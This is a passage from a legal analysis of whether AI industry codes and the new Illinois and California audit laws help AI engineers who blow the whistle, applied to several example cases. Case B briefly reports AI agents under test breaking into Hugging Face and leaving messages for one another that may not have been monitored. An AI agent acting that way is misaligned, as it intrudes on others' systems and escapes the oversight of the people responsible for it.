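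In *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014), Justice Patterson held for the majority of the Supreme Court of New Jersey that Hitesman's claim should never have reached the jury. A code can support a claim only if it governs the employer and distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable conduct. The nurses' code directed Hitesman to act when he saw poor care, but it contained no standard for controlling infections, and he conceded that it did not govern the nursing home. The home's own documents did not mention infection control.

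Like Pierce, Hitesman relied on a text that governed his own conduct, when he needed one that governed his employer's. He could have used better documents. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had published guidance on preventing infection, and a state regulation required nursing homes to have written policies on it. Hitesman referred vaguely to "standard precautions" in his testimony but never put the guidance or the regulation in evidence. Justice Albin, dissenting, thought he had said enough.

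### The condition for using a code

Under these decisions, a private code has to regulate what the company does, make clear which conduct is acceptable, and protect the public, not just the profession. For claims based on public policy, Patterson quoted an earlier ruling that required "a high degree of public certitude" about what is acceptable. A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the standard, but the standard itself has to be clear.

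The successful employees whom Patterson discussed had usually relied on both a private code or guideline and public law. One who objected to the concentration of benzene in Mobil's gasoline could cite a Japanese petroleum association's guideline against selling such fuel, as well as American and Japanese regulations. In an older case, a pharmacist objected to his employer's plan to close the pharmacy while the surrounding grocery store stayed open. The pharmacists' code applied to both him and his employer, and it supported state laws on running a pharmacy. Neither case shows that the private code or guideline would have been enough without public law.

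An AI engineer would face further obstacles. New Jersey's statute mentions professional codes only in its provisions on patient care. Other employees have to rely on a public policy clause, which protects them if they object to a practice or refuse to take part in it. Patterson pointed out in a footnote that the statute has no matching clause for reports to public bodies. An engineer who relied on an industry code might therefore be protected for arguing with a manager but not for writing to the Attorney General. Courts in California, where most frontier developers are based, are stricter. They look for public policy in constitutions, statutes and regulations, so an industry code can help mainly by showing what one of those requires.

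### Which AI codes meet it?

Five texts are plausible candidates. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on the safety and security of the most capable models. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has a code of ethics for computing professionals and wrote another for software engineers with the IEEE Computer Society.

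| Text | Whom it binds | Relevant requirements | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter (2025) | Companies that sign it | Evaluate models before release; give evaluators adequate time; report serious incidents by fixed deadlines | How much risk the company may accept |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Organisations that adopt it | Assess risks and effects on people; carry out internal audits; give staff a way to report concerns | How much risk is acceptable, and which of the listed controls apply |
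| NIST framework (2023) | Nobody, since it is voluntary | Stop development or deployment in a safe manner when catastrophic risks are present, until they can be managed | How much risk an organisation may tolerate |
| ACM code (2018) | Individual members | Report signs of risk that might result in harm | What the employer must do |
| Software engineers' code (1999) | Individual engineers and managers | Approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests | Which tests are appropriate |

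The EU code comes closest. It governs the company's conduct, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, though Meta refused. Some of its provisions give specific time periods. It gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations, and it sets a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less exact on the central question of when a model is too dangerous. Each signatory defines its own risk levels and decides which are acceptable, so an employee can show that the company ignored its own limit, but not that the limit was too high.

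Under the EU AI Act, a company can show that it has met its duties by following the code or by other means, so a signatory that breaks the code does not automatically break the law. Still, an employee who sees a signatory abandon a promised safeguard without replacing it has good grounds for believing that the company is neglecting its duty to reduce systemic risk. The Whistleblower Directive covers that belief because it concerns a breach of EU law.

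The code also describes a company with a healthy risk culture as one that does not retaliate against people for giving the authorities information about systemic risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. The information does not have to reveal a violation. This covers more than most whistleblower statutes do, but the final text lists it only as an example of such a culture. A March 2025 draft had made it a separate commitment. An engineer dismissed by a signatory could not sue under the code itself. The engineer would need a national whistleblower law or an employment contract, and could use the company's signature as evidence of what it had agreed was fair.

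**ISO/IEC 42001** also governs the organisation, and outside bodies certify companies that meet it, as one did for Anthropic in January 2025. But it covers how a company makes decisions, so a certified developer could assess a risk, record it, accept it and release a dangerous model while still complying with the standard. An employee can use the standard to show that the company never did a required assessment, which is a good answer to the objection in *Hitesman* for that assessment. It doesn't help an employee who thinks the company did the assessment but reached the wrong conclusion.

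**The NIST framework** gives the most direct instruction of the five, as it advises stopping when catastrophic risks are present. An engineer in Case A, where a company releases a model that helps to make a biological weapon, might find it useful to quote. But the framework also says it "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and companies are free to ignore it. A court that wanted a high degree of certainty would probably not find it in the framework.

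The professional codes resemble the one Hitesman relied on without success. The ACM code suggests that a member may have to "blow the whistle" if leaders do not act, but that instruction is addressed to the employee. The software engineers' code might offer more protection when an employee refuses an order. Pollock accepted that professionals may have to decline work that their codes forbid, so an engineer whose manager tells her to approve an untested model could argue that the code forbids her to approve it. The code also tells managers not to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project.

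That argument is weakened by the fact that Pollock was writing about recognised professions such as medicine. Most AI engineers need no licence, and many belong to no professional society. Dana Gold of the Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget that the technology industry should adopt professional standards like those of engineers, lawyers and doctors. A licensing system would make an engineer's refusal easier to defend, since she could lose her licence by obeying. But a code for engineers would still set few rules for companies. Gold also suggested that employers promise in contracts not to retaliate, which deals with that problem more directly because it binds the employer.

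### How a voluntary standard can become binding

A company can turn an industry standard into a legal duty by writing it into a document that the law enforces. California's SB 53 and a similar Illinois act require a large developer's published framework to describe how the company approaches incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If the company commits in its framework to an impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 for every model, skipping one violates the framework and therefore the statute. If it writes only that ISO/IEC 42001 "informed" its approach, it has made almost no commitment that it could violate. Patterson drew a similar distinction in *Hitesman* between the nursing home's handbook and a guide from an earlier case about a teacher in a school metal shop. The guide could support a claim because it had incorporated state safety regulations.

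An Illinois bill could let employees report a breach of non-binding federal guidance as a violation of law. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, SB 315, requires a state agency to designate one or more federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least roughly as strict as the state act. A developer may choose to comply with a designated document instead, but if it then falls short, it violates the Illinois act. The NIST framework wouldn't qualify in its present form, because a designated document must require incident reports and outside audits.

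### Outside auditors in Illinois and California

Even a clear standard doesn't help an employee who cannot find out whether the company is meeting it. Auditors can check compliance if the company has to open its records to them. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which the California and New York acts do not. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws, which rely mainly on companies' own accounts of their compliance.

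Under the engrossed text, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its published framework and met the act's other transparency duties. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

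Illinois's frontier AI safety act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting among the act's distinctive features. A safety engineer in Illinois should therefore have a way to report concerns during 2027, but no required audit to cite.

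California chose a voluntary system when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organizations*, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. No company has to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the system as a "voluntary flexible framework". The federal FRONTIER Act would use the same name for its licensed verifiers but would require the largest developers to hire them.

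A designated organization must report each year on its standards and methods. Over time these reports could give employees a public description of how qualified outsiders test a frontier model, which the AI field now lacks. An engineer could then say that her company's test of a filter omitted a step that every designated auditor includes. The statute doesn't make that omission unlawful, and it states that failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability. To be protected under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, she would still need to connect the omission to a legal duty, such as a promise in the company's SB 53 framework.

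### Does a good audit protect the company?

An early version of SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). A company with such a certificate would have had a lot to lose if an employee questioned it.

The enacted law drops the immunity. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the developer had an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury may treat the audit as a sign of care and still find the company liable. Taken literally, the provision concerns only whether an audit took place, so a developer could cite one it had failed. The injured person would presumably then show the jury the findings.

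In Illinois, the audit section of the engrossed text does not make a favourable report a defence. The Attorney General, who alone enforces the act, could still sue over a deviation that the auditor missed or thought minor. Latham & Watkins put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The closest thing to a defence is the option of following a designated federal standard, because a developer that meets it counts as complying with the state act to that extent.

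None of these provisions determines whether a whistleblower's claim succeeds. SB 813's rule on evidence applies when someone alleges that an AI system caused harm, but a dismissed engineer alleges that her employer harmed her. In her case, the audit matters mainly as evidence of what she could reasonably have believed.

### Can an audit make a belief reasonable?

If a court applied the federal disinterested-observer test to an employee of an AI company, the effect of an audit would depend on when it appeared and how much of it the employee could read.

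| Situation when the employee reports a breach | Likely effect of the audit |
|---|---|
| A published audit lists the same breach as a material deviation | Strong support for the belief |
| A published audit found substantial compliance, and the employee has no other evidence | The belief is hard to defend |
| A published audit found substantial compliance, but the employee ran a failed test that the auditor never saw | The belief can still be reasonable |
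| The reassuring finding is in a passage that the company redacted | Little effect, unless the employee could have obtained it another way |
| The audit appears a month after the report | No effect, unless it reflects facts the employee could have known earlier |

The third situation may be the most important. The Illinois text entitles the auditor to all materials it reasonably needs, so the engineer who ran a hidden test could report the concealment as a violation, much as she could under the FRONTIER Act. She may also be the only person able to report it, because the developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

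To assess substantial compliance, the auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. If an employee reports that a model endangers the public, the company cannot refute her claim just by producing an audit report that says it followed its framework. The audit would count against her claim only if the auditor had examined the danger she described. The auditor might have done so when checking the company's risk assessments, but the act does not require the auditor to declare the model safe.

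Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to particular government bodies and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside auditors. An engineer in San Francisco who quietly corrects an auditor's mistake may therefore have no claim if the company finds out and dismisses her. She would be safer reporting the mistake to the Attorney General or to a manager with power to correct it, though bypassing the auditor is awkward. A legislature could solve this by protecting reports to auditors too.

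### Codes and audits in Cases A to D

In Case A, the EU code requires signatories to consider the risk that a model will help with biological weapons, and to decide before release whether that risk is acceptable. An engineer in Europe could report that the company released the model even though the test result exceeded the company's own limit. The variant with conventional explosives is harder because the code's list of risks that every signatory must assess covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not explosives. The engineer would have to argue that the company should have identified the danger under its general duty to look for other risks to public safety.

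In Case B, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. If the incident met the EU code's definition of a serious cybersecurity breach, the code's five-day reporting deadline would have been useful. OpenAI had evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so the first report would have been due around 25 July. An annual audit would be too slow to report an incident within days. But an auditor who reviewed internal controls in the spring might have asked who was reading the messages the agents left one another, and an employee could have cited a critical finding from that review in June.

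For Case C, where a chatbot fosters dependence and delusions, ISO/IEC 42001 is more useful than the texts written for catastrophes because it requires organisations to consider an AI system's effects on individuals and groups. If the company claimed to follow the standard but never assessed how long conversations affected vulnerable users, the employee could point to a specific omission. To gain protection under section 1102.5, the employee would still have to show a possible violation of law, such as misleading customers by advertising the company's certificate.

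The testers in Case D, who thought OpenAI had rushed its testing of GPT-4o, would gain the most. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum testing time, but they could compare the one-week schedule with the EU code's example of 20 business days. The company could reply that this figure is only an example and that its methods were unusually quick. But it would then have to explain why a quarter of the time was enough, while in 2024 the burden was on the testers to explain why the schedule was too short.

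### Standards written by the companies they bind

The advantages of industry codes are speed and expertise. The EU code took less than ten months from the first meeting of its drafting groups to the final text, far less time than the American nuclear regulator took to define a substantial safety hazard. Hundreds of researchers, companies and civil society groups commented during that time. Experts who work for developers and evaluators can also contribute to a code without the government having to hire them first.

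The same people have an interest in a lenient standard. That may be one reason all five texts either leave the hardest judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the company or do not address it. SB 813 is meant to limit this problem by requiring the state's working groups to include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Competitors may expose one another's excuses, but they also share an interest in avoiding expensive tests. Auditors have a milder conflict of interest. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer that dislikes its auditor can hire a different one the next year.

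These conflicts are a good reason not to let industry codes replace the danger test or the law's own minimum standards, but a weaker reason to ignore codes altogether. It is hard for companies to call a standard unreasonable when they helped write it. For example, a developer that signed the EU code can't easily claim that nobody could have known evaluators need adequate time.

Under SB 813, a company is not liable merely for departing from a recognised standard, because it may have found a better method. A legislature could keep that rule and still protect an employee who reports a departure that matters for safety, just as it could protect one who reports a breach of the company's internal protocols. The company could still use its own method, but it could not dismiss the employee for asking whether that method was as good as the standard.
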